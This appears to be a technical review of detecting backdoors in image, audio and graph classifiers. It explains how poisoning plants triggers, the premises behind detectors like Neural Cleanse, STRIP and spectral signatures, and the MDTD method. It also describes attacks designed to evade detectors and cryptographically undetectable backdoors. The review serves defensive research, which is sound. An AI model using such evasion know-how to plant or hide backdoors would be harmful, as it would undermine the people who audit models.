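# Detecting backdoors in image, audio and graph neural networks with one method

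## Triggers in images, audio and graphs, and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker either trains the behaviour into the network or writes it directly into the weights. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. In many papers, backdoors are called trojans. In the simplest case, the network is a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, and the trigger makes it output a target class that the attacker chose in advance. The usual example is a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a small sticker on it.

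According to *BadGraph* (2025), a paper on backdoors in graph-generating models, Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks in 2017 by placing special marks on some of the images in a training set. Other researchers have since extended the attack to speech and to graphs, which represent things like molecules and social networks. Detectors have been slower to spread, and researchers designed most of them for images. Whether one method can work for all three depends on what triggers look like in each kind of data and on what we want the detector to report.

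### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes the method. The attacker picks a small number M of the N training examples, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class and returns them to the training set. The fraction M/N is the poisoning rate. Training then proceeds as usual, adjusting the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels. The poisoned examples may have quite different content, but they share the same trigger and label, so the network learns to connect the two.

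An attacker can plant a backdoor without tampering with the training program, for example by contributing poisoned examples to a crowdsourced dataset. An attacker who controls the training, or who publishes a finished network for others to download, has further options, such as editing the weights. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, so they pass a check for mislabelled data. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers rarely test against these attacks.

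A network's accuracy on clean examples reveals little about whether it has a backdoor. In *MDTD*, a paper that proposes a single detector for images, audio and graphs, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) trained one clean and six backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The clean network classified 82.6% of the test images correctly. The backdoored networks classified between 81.1% and 81.7% correctly, and each sent at least 97% of triggered images to the target class. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for graphs in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, the first paper to plant a backdoor in a graph neural network. They trained a network to spot fake Twitter accounts from the web of connections around each account. Their backdoor lowered accuracy on clean graphs by 3 percentage points and worked on 90% of the graphs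 that received the trigger. An attacker has reason to keep this loss small, because a buyer who saw poor accuracy on a validation set might not deploy the network.

Some attacks reduce accuracy more than this. On a collection of flower photographs, one of the six triggers that Rajabi and colleagues tried lowered the network's accuracy from 50.6% to 44.7%. But detecting that loss requires a clean network trained on the same data for comparison, and a person who has downloaded a model does not usually have one.

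Bad behaviour on clean inputs does not prove that a network has a backdoor. A network that keeps misclassifying one category may simply be badly trained, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. Clean networks also learn accidental shortcuts, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and an outsider can exploit these much like a planted trigger. False alarms of this sort were a problem throughout the programme.

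### Three kinds of input

Images are the simplest case. An image is a grid of fixed width and height, and each pixel holds a number between 0 and 1, or three such numbers if the image is in colour. Rajabi and colleagues resized all their images to 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 numbers for a colour image. Each number has a fixed place in the grid and can be raised or lowered by a tiny amount. Because the values are bounded, it also makes sense to compare the sizes of changes in different images.

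Digital audio is a list of measurements of a sound wave, typically 16,000 or 44,100 per second, according to *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper on attacking speech recognition. Recordings vary in length. They also vary in loudness, so noise of a given strength may drown out one recording and go unheard in another. Many audio networks take as input a spectrogram instead of the wave itself. A spectrogram is a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and each moment. Rajabi and colleagues used spectrograms of one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "stop" and "left". A spectrogram resembles a picture, but shifting it upwards raises every frequency in the recording, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows the same dog when shifted upwards.

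A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes could be atoms and the edges chemical bonds. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. Graphs can differ in size within a dataset, and their average size differs between datasets. The Bitcoin transaction graphs that Zhang and colleagues used have about 12 nodes on average, and their graphs of scientific collaborations have about 73. The nodes have no natural order and no coordinates. One can write the edges as a matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes are joined and a 0 elsewhere, but renumbering the nodes rearranges the matrix without changing the graph. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can.

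Graph neural networks cope with this by message passing. Every node v starts with its features as a vector h_v, and in each round k the network updates that vector from the vectors of the node's neighbours, N(v):

h_v(k+1) = U( h_v(k), A({ h_u(k) : u ∈ N(v) }) )

Here A combines the neighbours' vectors without regard to their order, for example by averaging them, and U merges the result with the node's current vector. After K rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within K steps of it. To classify a whole graph, the network pools all the node vectors into one and predicts the class from it. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, also covers networks that label single nodes or edges, where an attacker may want to corrupt only one part of a large graph.

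### A simple trigger for each

The classic trigger for images is a white square. The attacker sets a small block of pixels to their maximum value in the same place on every poisoned picture, and the network learns, for example, to classify a bird with a white square as a frog.

The audio version is a short stretch of noise. Rajabi and colleagues generated one fixed noise pattern t, of length w, and put it into a recording x from moment i onwards:

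x'[i : i+w] = (1 − a) · x[i : i+w] + a · t

When a = 1, the noise replaces that part of the recording. Their second attack used values of a between 0.05 and 0.2, so the noise was faint and the original sound dominated. The recording is unchanged outside the interval.

For graphs, Zhang and colleagues used a small subgraph as the trigger. The attacker first chooses its number of nodes and its density, which is the share of possible edges that exist. Five nodes allow ten edges, so a density of 0.8 means about eight. A random procedure then draws the edges. To insert a five-node trigger, the attacker picks five nodes of the victim graph at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. This adds no nodes, and the five keep their links to the rest of the graph. If the trigger joined all five nodes to each other, a defender might be able to find it by searching for complete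 subgraphs, which may be rare in clean data.

### Where triggers differ

Three properties of a trigger matter for detection. It can be local, occupying a small part of the input, or spread over the whole input. It can be fixed, meaning the same for every input, or input-specific, meaning the attacker computes a new one for each input. It can also be hidden, or it can be visible or audible. These properties combine fairly freely.

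| Trigger | Input | Extent | Form | Would a person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | Image | Local | Fixed | Yes |
| Sepia filter | Image | Whole image | Fixed filter | Yes, but may take it for a style |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | Image | Whole image | Usually classed as input-specific | Hardly |
| Inserted noise | Audio | Local | Fixed | Often |
| Converted voice | Audio | Whole recording | Input-specific | Perhaps not |
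| Random subgraph | Graph | Local | Fixed | Not by looking |

A trigger's extent matters because many detectors search for a compact patch that changes the network's output. Reese and colleagues gave some of their test networks triggers that break this assumption by applying a colour filter to the whole picture, and called them "Instagram" triggers. Audio triggers also differ in extent. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in speech models, compares spectrograms of a short added tone, which alters one region, with those of triggers that reshape the entire spectrum without a listener noticing.

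The line between fixed and input-specific triggers is not sharp. WaNet bends every picture with the same distortion field, so its trigger is fixed in one sense, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the picture. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences on images, text and audio, lists it as specific to each sample. The sepia filter could be classed the same way, since its effect on pixel values also depends on the picture. The important difference for a detector is whether it could cut the trigger out of one input, paste it onto another and get the same effect. It could do this with the white square, but not with a converted voice or with the audio compression that *GDBack* (2026), another paper on audio attacks, mentions as a trigger, because neither is a separate part of the input. Some graph attacks likewise generate a new subgraph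 to suit each victim graph.

Attackers hide triggers from people more than from programs. One audio trigger described in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is an ultrasonic tone, which people cannot hear but software may easily detect if it examines the right frequencies. Few people could spot five rewired nodes in a graph of seventy by eye, so a graph trigger is hidden in practice if its subgraph does not stand out statistically from those in clean data.

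Some triggers also work only under certain conditions. TrojAI included triggers that worked on only one class of object, in one position, or in one colour. When training those networks, the researchers also showed the same patch on other classes with the correct labels, so that the network would not respond to the patch alone. If a detector pastes a suspected trigger onto images that don't meet the condition, the backdoor will not activate.

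Published tests cover these possibilities very unevenly. According to Abad and colleagues, most evaluations use simple, visible patches. The four audio attacks in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues all use fixed triggers, although attacks that tailor the trigger to the recording already existed. A detector's good average may therefore reflect its performance on white squares and noise bursts much more than on the other triggers in the table.

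### Checking an input and checking a model

Backdoor detectors work at either the input level or the model level. An input-level detector runs while the network is in use and checks each incoming input for a trigger. Wang and colleagues write this as a function D(x, f) of an input x and a network f, which returns 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. A model-level detector is given only the network, before anyone relies on it, and determines whether it contains a backdoor. TrojAI concentrated on model-level detection because many organisations acquire models from elsewhere and never see how the supplier trained them.

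The input-level question is in some ways easier, because during an attack the trigger is present in the input. But the detector has to run on every input for as long as the network is in service, and it has nothing to find until someone attacks. A model-level detector can decide whether a network has a backdoor before the network is put into service, but it must find signs of a trigger it has never seen, either by reconstructing one or by looking for oddities in the weights. Model-level detectors are also harder to test, because testing one requires many networks, some clean and some backdoored, while one backdoored network and a few thousand inputs are enough to test an input-level detector. TrojAI trained 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors.

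A third kind of method searches a training set for poisoned examples. Yu and colleagues group these methods with input-level ones under "data-level" detection. But the methods that search training sets usually need a batch containing both clean and poisoned examples, which a user who receives inputs one at a time cannot supply.

### Measuring success, and the two F1 scores

The attacker's measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Careful experimenters leave out inputs that already belonged to the target class, since assigning them to that class is correct. The detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. In model-level detection, these rates count backdoored and clean models instead of inputs. Some papers report a false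 acceptance rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, and a false rejection rate, which is the same as the false positive rate.

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together as the threshold moves. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of missed triggers and false alarms are equal.

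The F1 score needs a warning, because two different quantities go by that name. The usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that really contain a trigger. Rajabi and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, the latter being one minus the false positive rate:

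F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The two formulas can give very different scores for the same detector on the same data. In one of the image tests by Yu and colleagues, STRIP, a detector that mixes each input with others and checks whether the network's answer changes, caught 55% of the triggered images and had an F1 of 0.49 by the usual formula. The accuracy they report implies that it wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the clean images. With those rates, the other formula gives a score of 0.69.

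Roughly a tenth of the images in that test contained a trigger. If only one in a hundred did, the usual F1 would drop to about 0.12, because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections, while the other version would stay at 0.69. Both versions are valid, but the usual F1 reflects what a user would experience at a given rate of attack, while the other describes the detector regardless of that rate. Scores of one kind therefore cannot be compared with scores of the other.

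### Two meanings of "one method"

The claim that one method works on images, audio and graphs can mean that the same procedure works on each after adjustment, or that a single trained detector works on all three with its settings fixed. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not support it.

Rajabi and colleagues make the first claim. Their detector applies the same rule to every type of data, but its threshold is set using a small number of clean examples of the type being checked (500 for images and for speech, between 100 and 500 for graphs). This step, called calibration, is a modest demand, since most work on defences assumes that the user has some trusted clean data. Wang and colleagues, who work only on speech, make a similar demand. They keep the same settings across speech models and re-estimate only normal behaviour, again from clean recordings.

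Adapting a detector to a new kind of data may take much more than changing a threshold. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that reconstructs triggers, expects inputs of a fixed size, and Yu and colleagues could not use it on text or audio without modification. In TrojAI, teams that moved from one kind of data to another kept roughly the same technique but still had to do significant work to make it function. The programme covered images, text, game-playing agents and cybersecurity data, but did not get to audio. With enough rebuilding, a method is no longer the same method, so it is fair to ask of any general detector how much its designers had to change and whether they needed triggered examples to do it.

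## Why one detection rule might work on every kind of data

A detection rule should move most easily from images to audio and graphs if it never mentions pixels. Most backdoor detectors rest on at least one of four premises about how a backdoored network treats a trigger, and all four concern the network's behaviour:

1. Distance: a triggered input lies unusually far from the decision boundary, the set of points where the network's answer changes from one class to another.
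2. Survival: a triggered input keeps its label under heavy disturbance of everything else in it.
3. Shortcut: an unusually small change moves inputs of every class into the target class.
4. Separation: triggered inputs form a group of their own in the network's internal features.

The common idea is that a trigger has to override everything else in an input. A network that classifies birds, trucks and ships as frogs because of one white square must give the square much more weight than feathers or wheels, and this imbalance should leave traces.

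### Distance from the decision boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score, w·x + b, from the input x, a vector of weights w and a constant b, and chooses a class only by whether the score is positive. The distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

Suppose ‖w‖ = 2 and the target class is the positive one. A clean input with a score of 1 is 0.5 from the boundary, and a triggered input with a score of 6 is 3 from it. A detector that flags inputs more than 1 from the boundary catches the triggered input but not the clean one. But if the trigger is weak and the score only reaches 1.2, the distance is 0.6, just 0.1 more than the clean input's. The distances of clean inputs normally differ by more than that, so no threshold can separate the triggered input from clean ones.

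The attacker needs only a positive score, but a trigger can overshoot. One reason is that a fixed trigger adds the same amount to every score. If inputs of the other class have scores between −5 and −1, the trigger must add more than 5 to move them all, and those that started at −1 end up above 4. An attacker who computes a new trigger for each input can add just enough to bring every score to 1.2. So, at least in the linear case, the distance premise depends largely on the trigger being fixed.

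Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula. A substitute comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an input many times and record the network's answer each time. The "smoothed" classifier returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change anywhere within a distance

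R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, and nobody can certify a larger radius from those two probabilities alone. In the linear example with σ = 1, about 69% of noisy copies of the clean input keep their label, against 73% for the weak trigger and 99.9% for the strong one. The formula turns these shares back into 0.5, 0.6 and 3. For a deep network the match is looser, because R describes the smoothed classifier and not the original one.

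Rajabi and colleagues estimated this radius for 200 clean and 200 triggered images in each of 30 combinations of image collection and trigger. The triggered images had the larger average radius in 29 of the 30. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and ranged from 0.308 to 0.893 for triggered ones. The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs, where the average was 0.239 for triggered images and 0.308 for clean ones.

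The average radius of 0.893 recurs across collections with almost no spread, which suggests that the estimate has a ceiling, because even perfect agreement among a limited number of noisy copies certifies only a limited radius. Traffic signs with a coloured watermark had a larger average radius than clean signs (0.499), but the standard deviations were 0.235 and 0.326, so the radii of many watermarked and clean images must have overlapped.

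### Labels that survive disturbance

The survival premise is closely related to the distance premise. In the linear example, averaging two inputs averages their scores. If we average each input with a clean one that scores −3, the strongly triggered input drops from 6 to 1.5 and keeps its label. The clean input drops from 1 to −1 and changes label, as does the weakly triggered input, which drops to −0.9. STRIP, the input-mixing detector, relies on this effect.

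*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses noise in place of the second input. It makes three noisy copies of each training example, finds the largest change in any class's predicted probability for each copy, and averages the three changes to get a score. A low score is suspicious because it means the noise barely changed the prediction. The method sets its threshold using the scores of 100 clean examples, so that about 5% of clean data should fall below it. From the network, it needs only the output probabilities.

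Lin and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Their detector is certain to catch a poisoned example if the trigger δ is large enough:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

Here p is the target class's probability with the trigger present, p_t is an upper bound on its probability for noisy copies without the trigger, and ζ is an upper bound on the triggered example's own score. A defender cannot observe ζ, so Lin and colleagues substitute a value taken from the clean scores. The condition then concerns only the trigger's size, but the guarantee also needs the trigger to be robust to noise. For example, a large trigger might work only when every pixel of it is exact. A little noise would then destroy its effect, so the example's score would be high and the detector would miss it.

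Their bound on false alarms is about 6% with these settings. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with mildly unequal class sizes, the actual rates ranged from 3% to 25%, depending on the attack. The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the inspected ones behave alike. One possible reason for the gap is that the network was trained on the inspected examples, which could make its predictions steadier on them than on new examples.

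### Shortcuts into the target class

The shortcut premise leads to a test of the whole model. If a small white square moves any image into the class "frog", "frog" is easier to reach than the other classes, and a defender can detect this without seeing the square. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues turn this into a three-step search.

First, they pick a class and look for the smallest patch that sends clean images of all other classes into it. They describe a patch by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the image:

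x' = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

An optimiser adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise the classification error for the chosen class plus λ times the sum of the mask's values. λ changes during the search so that at least 99% of the images are classified as the chosen class. The method repeats this search for every class, then looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. It takes the absolute deviation of each class's mask size from the median size and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those deviations. A class counts as a backdoor's target if its mask is smaller than the median and the result is above 2.

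Suppose the mask sizes for five classes are 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100 and the median deviation is 5, so the class at 20 has an index of 80 / 7.4, or about 11. The class at 110 has an index of 1.3.

All six backdoored networks in the original tests had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The reconstructed triggers were sometimes very different from the real ones. In one face recognition network, the attacker's square had a mask area of 3,481, but the search found a working trigger with an area of 311 in another part of the image. Detection still works in such cases because the search only has to show that a shortcut exists. The search can be slow, and took 5.2 hours on a network with 1,283 classes.

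The outlier test cannot work with two classes, because both mask sizes are equally far from their median and so always have an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists two-class models among the cases that Neural Cleanse does not cover. This limitation matters outside images because several standard graph tasks, such as separating malware from harmless programs, have only two classes.

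Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) offer a theoretical version of the shortcut premise in *CBD*. They take one clean input from each of K classes, make noisy copies of it, and record the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. They average each class's share over the K inputs and keep the largest average. For a clean network with four classes, the result should be near 1/4. In a backdoored network, the target class has regions close to every input, so more noisy copies are assigned to it and the number rises. To set the threshold, they train a few clean networks of the same design as the suspect network, using the defender's small set of clean data, and compute the same number for each.

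They prove that the detector must raise an alarm if the trigger changes inputs by less than

σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where s is the threshold and π is the trigger's robustness, the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still reach the target class. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, a trigger with π = 0.98 is certain to be caught up to a size of about 2.3. At π = 0.7 the limit falls to about 0.8.

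Xiang and colleagues guarantee detection of small triggers, while Lin and colleagues guarantee it for large ones. Xiang's method examines the surroundings of clean inputs, where a large trigger leaves no sign, and Lin's examines the triggered input itself. Nobody has proved that the two ranges meet, so an attacker might still escape both methods. In tests on four image collections with small random triggers, Xiang and colleagues caught between 72% and 100% of backdoored networks, with false alarms on at most 10% of clean ones. They state their result for any classification domain, but they measure triggers by Euclidean distance and tested the method only on images.

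### A separate group in the features

The separation premise is that a network's late features, the numbers it computes just before its answer, should differ when two inputs get the same label for different reasons. For example, a backdoored network may label both an ordinary frog and a bird with a white square "frog", but it labels the bird that way because of the square.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which tests this on a suspect training set. The defender trains a network on the set and collects the last hidden layer's output for every example with a given label. The defender then compresses these outputs to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender must judge whether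 the split indicates poisoning. In clean classes, the clusters tended to be of similar size. In a poisoned class, one cluster held more than 99% of the poisoned examples, and its share of the class was about the same as the poison's. The method worked on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text.

Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace clusters with a single direction. For each label, the defender subtracts the average feature vector and finds the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most. Each example's outlier score is its squared extent along that direction, and the defender removes the highest scorers and retrains. Tran and colleagues prove that this can separate the groups if their means μ₁ and μ₂ are far enough apart:

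‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² now bounds the variance within each group in any direction. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned, the means must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart. At one in a hundred they must be about 24 apart. Raw images did not meet the practical need for separation: when Tran and colleagues ran the same procedure directly on pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. The network's training amplifies it.

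One detection rule might work on every kind of data because the test begins only after the network has turned its input into a vector. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same procedure for models that process program code. Both versions still need a whole batch of examples.

### What each premise needs from the input

None of the premises mentions pixels, but the tests built on them make demands that images happen to meet.

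| Premise | What the test needs | Images | Audio | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A distance and small steps | Available | Available for clips of equal length and loudness | Must be redefined for edges |
| Survival | A way to mix or disturb inputs | Average the pixels | Add the sounds | No natural mixture |
| Shortcut | Usually a fixed size and gradients | Available | Needs a fixed length; the trigger may move in time | Must search over subgraphs |
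| Separation | Feature vectors from many inputs | Available | Available | Available after pooling |

Audio needs fairly modest changes. Adding two recordings is, if anything, more natural than averaging two photographs, but Euclidean distance works less well. Delaying a spoken word by a tenth of a second can put the new recording far from the original by this measure, even though a listener would hardly notice the difference. A Neural Cleanse mask also fixes the trigger in one place, whereas a burst of noise might work anywhere in the recording.

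Graphs are harder to blend, partly because the result depends on how their nodes are numbered. Suppose we average the edge matrices of two graphs, each with three nodes and one edge. If both edges join nodes 1 and 2, the average is the same graph. Renumbering the second graph so that its edge joins nodes 2 and 3 doesn't change that graph, but the average now has two edges of weight one half, which may mean nothing in a molecule. If the graphs have different numbers of nodes, their matrices can't be averaged at all. A defender could instead replace part of one graph with part of another, but would have to decide which part, and might cut out the trigger.

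Distance has a similar problem. The defender can count how many edges must change before the label does, but the count is a whole number, and if most clean graphs need one or two changes, there is little room for a threshold. The defender could instead vary only the node features, but this may miss a trigger made only of edges. The certified radius also needs adapting, because Gaussian noise certifies a ball in Euclidean space. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions for regions of other shapes. For edges, the obvious candidate is to flip each one with some small probability.

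*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random feature vectors straight into a network's final layers and checks whether the network assigns an abnormal share of them to one class. This relies on a version of the shortcut premise, that a backdoor tends to enlarge the target class's region in feature space. Because the test needs no images, sounds or graphs, it should in principle apply to any classifier with such final layers. The evidence for it comes from image attacks such as BadNets and Blended.

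### Triggers that break the premises

Lin and colleagues ran their own detector and twelve others on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, so readers can see which triggers defeat the assumptions behind which detectors. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images each method caught, with the percentage of false alarms in brackets. The largest class was twice the size of the smallest.

| Trigger | RPP (noise) | STRIP (mixing) | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
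|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 97 (3) | 90 (19) | 56 (1) | 56 (16) |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 91 (9) | 11 (33) | 60 (8) | 58 (7) |
| Input-specific, invisible (ISSBA) | 89 (11) | 40 (23) | 40 (2) | 44 (10) |
| Patch designed to avoid separation | 87 (5) | 85 (24) | 12 (3) | 21 (17) |
| Blend designed to avoid separation | 87 (11) | 81 (26) | 16 (4) | 21 (13) |

STRIP flagged clean images three times as often as warped ones, probably because it blends each image with a second, unwarped picture, which disrupts the warping that serves as the trigger. Random noise leaves the warping in place, and the noise test still works. The premise that the trigger survives therefore holds only for some disturbances, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot be sure which ones.

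The last two rows show attacks that Qi, Xie and colleagues designed to break the separation premise in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). They add the trigger to some training images but leave the correct labels on a fraction of them. The network then cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image, which brings the two groups of features closer together. To keep the attack effective, they train with weakened and partial triggers and use the full-strength trigger only after training. Both feature-based methods miss most of the poison in these attacks, while the performance of the two methods based on survival drops only slightly.

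Separation can also fail without such measures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defence was given the class to search and could flag 135 images, yet it found none of the poisoned images in most pairs of classes. In the TrojAI final report, the Indiana University team explains more generally that detectability depends on the distance between the network's normal task and the backdoor task, so an attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by making the two tasks similar.

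The shortcut premise can fail in different ways. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse stopped working once the white square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, because the target class's mask was then as large as the others. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that Neural Cleanse can also miss triggers spread across the whole input, such as blends and warps, and that newer methods search in feature space for this reason. If an attack shifts every class to the next one, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4, no single class is easier to reach than the rest.

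A trigger that works on only one source class also hides the shortcut, since no small patch moves all the other classes to the target. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target separately, which for 43 traffic signs takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. The pairwise search succeeded in their one test, on handwritten digits. Source-specific triggers probably weaken the survival premise too, because mixing in other content dilutes the source-class features the trigger needs. Their effect on separation is less clear. Qi and colleagues found that a known source-specific attack still left a visible gap between the groups when training used standard data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images).

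Weak triggers, the problem in the linear example, can force an attacker to poison more data. Lin and colleagues report that at a low poisoning rate, shrinking the trigger cut the attack success rate to around 20%. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% restored it to over 90%. Their detector still caught 99.7% of these weak triggers when the classes were the same size, with 15.9% false alarms. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, it caught 46.5%.

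### Limits on any rule

A detection rule has to assume something about the attacker unless the number of possible inputs is very small. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, even for a detector that has the whole training set, fully knows the clean data's distribution, and only has to decide whether someone has poisoned the set. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss.

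When the number of possible inputs, |X|, is finite, the training set must grow roughly with the square root of |X|. An image in CIFAR-10's format can take 256³⁰⁷² values, so the required number of examples has about 3,700 digits. Even a graph with twelve labelled nodes has 2⁶⁶ possible patterns of edges, and the formula requires more than three billion training graphs for an error rate of 10% when clean and poisoned data overlap by at most 10%. These figures are for the worst case over all conceivable data and attacks, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors succeed in particular settings. Those detectors rely on assumptions about the attack, and the four premises are assumptions of this kind.

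Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask how well a defender can detect trigger inputs if the attacker may alter the network in any way. In their game, the attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and must change the function's output on that input while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender is given either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

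With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC · ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. To achieve this, the defender learns the function afresh from a few random examples, predicts the label of the suspect input, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the vote disagrees with the network's answer, the input is suspicious. The argument treats inputs as plain strings of bits and doesn't require measuring distances between them or mixing them, so it applies equally to encoded images, recordings and graphs.

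The difficulty is computational. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can win for general circuits of moderate size, a class broad enough to include neural networks. Model-level detection is even harder. They cite a 2022 construction by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor, so that a defender who can only query the network cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in one version of the 2022 work, an attacker without the secret could do better than one who had it. The 2026 paper's construction gives the holder of the secret a provably exponential advantage.

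The four premises can be useful against attackers who do none of this and only poison a dataset with white squares. But Pichler and colleagues complain that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, although most models a user meets are probably clean. Clean networks can also have classes that are easy to reach and inputs that lie far from the boundary, so a detector needs testing on them as well.

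## One detector tested on images, graphs and audio

Rajabi and colleagues tested one detector, MDTD (Multi-Domain Trojan Detector), on images, graphs and speech, which is rare in this field. Abad and colleagues counted 140 defences that work on a single kind of data and 20 that work on several, and most of those 20 examine a model's parameters. MDTD instead examines inputs and relies on the distance premise. It measures how much an input must change before the network gives a different answer, then compares the result with the same measurement for clean examples.

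### Measuring the distance

The certified radius would serve as a measure of distance, but it takes many noisy copies of every input. MDTD looks for one small change that is enough to alter the network's answer. The search methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight alterations that make a network err. For an input x with label y, the aim is to find the change δ that minimises

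−ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖

Here f is the network and ℓ measures how far its output is from the label y. The first term falls as the change pushes the output away from y, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them.

Rajabi and colleagues define y as the input's true label, but in practice y must be the label the network assigns, because a user doesn't know the true label of an incoming image. Also, if the network classifies a bird with a white square as a frog, its output already differs from the true label, so the smallest change needed would be zero.

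*A Multi-Domain Trojan Detector for Deep Neural Networks* (Asokraj, 2023), a master's thesis on the image and graph parts of the same project, describes three ways to run the search. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the loss. It moves every number in that direction by the same amount, ε, and increases ε until the label changes. The iterative version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Both methods need access to the network's weights. HopSkipJump needs only the labels the network returns, and estimates the direction by testing many altered copies of the input.

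Each method finds a point across the boundary that may not be the nearest, so it can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. This does little harm in a linear classifier. Suppose each input in the earlier linear example consists of two numbers, with weights 1.6 and 1.2. The one-step method then gives 0.505 instead of 0.5 for the clean input, and 3.03 instead of 3 for the strongly triggered one. Both are 1% too large, but the error cancels out because the threshold comes from distances with the same error. When the boundary is curved, the error can vary between inputs and make clean and triggered inputs harder to tell apart.

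### Setting the threshold

The user measures the distances of a set of clean examples and works out their mean μ and standard deviation σ. From here on, δ stands for the length of the change. The detector flags a new input if

|δ − μ| > ασ

Walter Shewhart published this kind of rule in 1931, for quality control in factories. If clean distances follow a Gaussian distribution and the user will tolerate a false positive rate of γ, the right multiplier is

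α = √2 · erfc⁻¹(γ)

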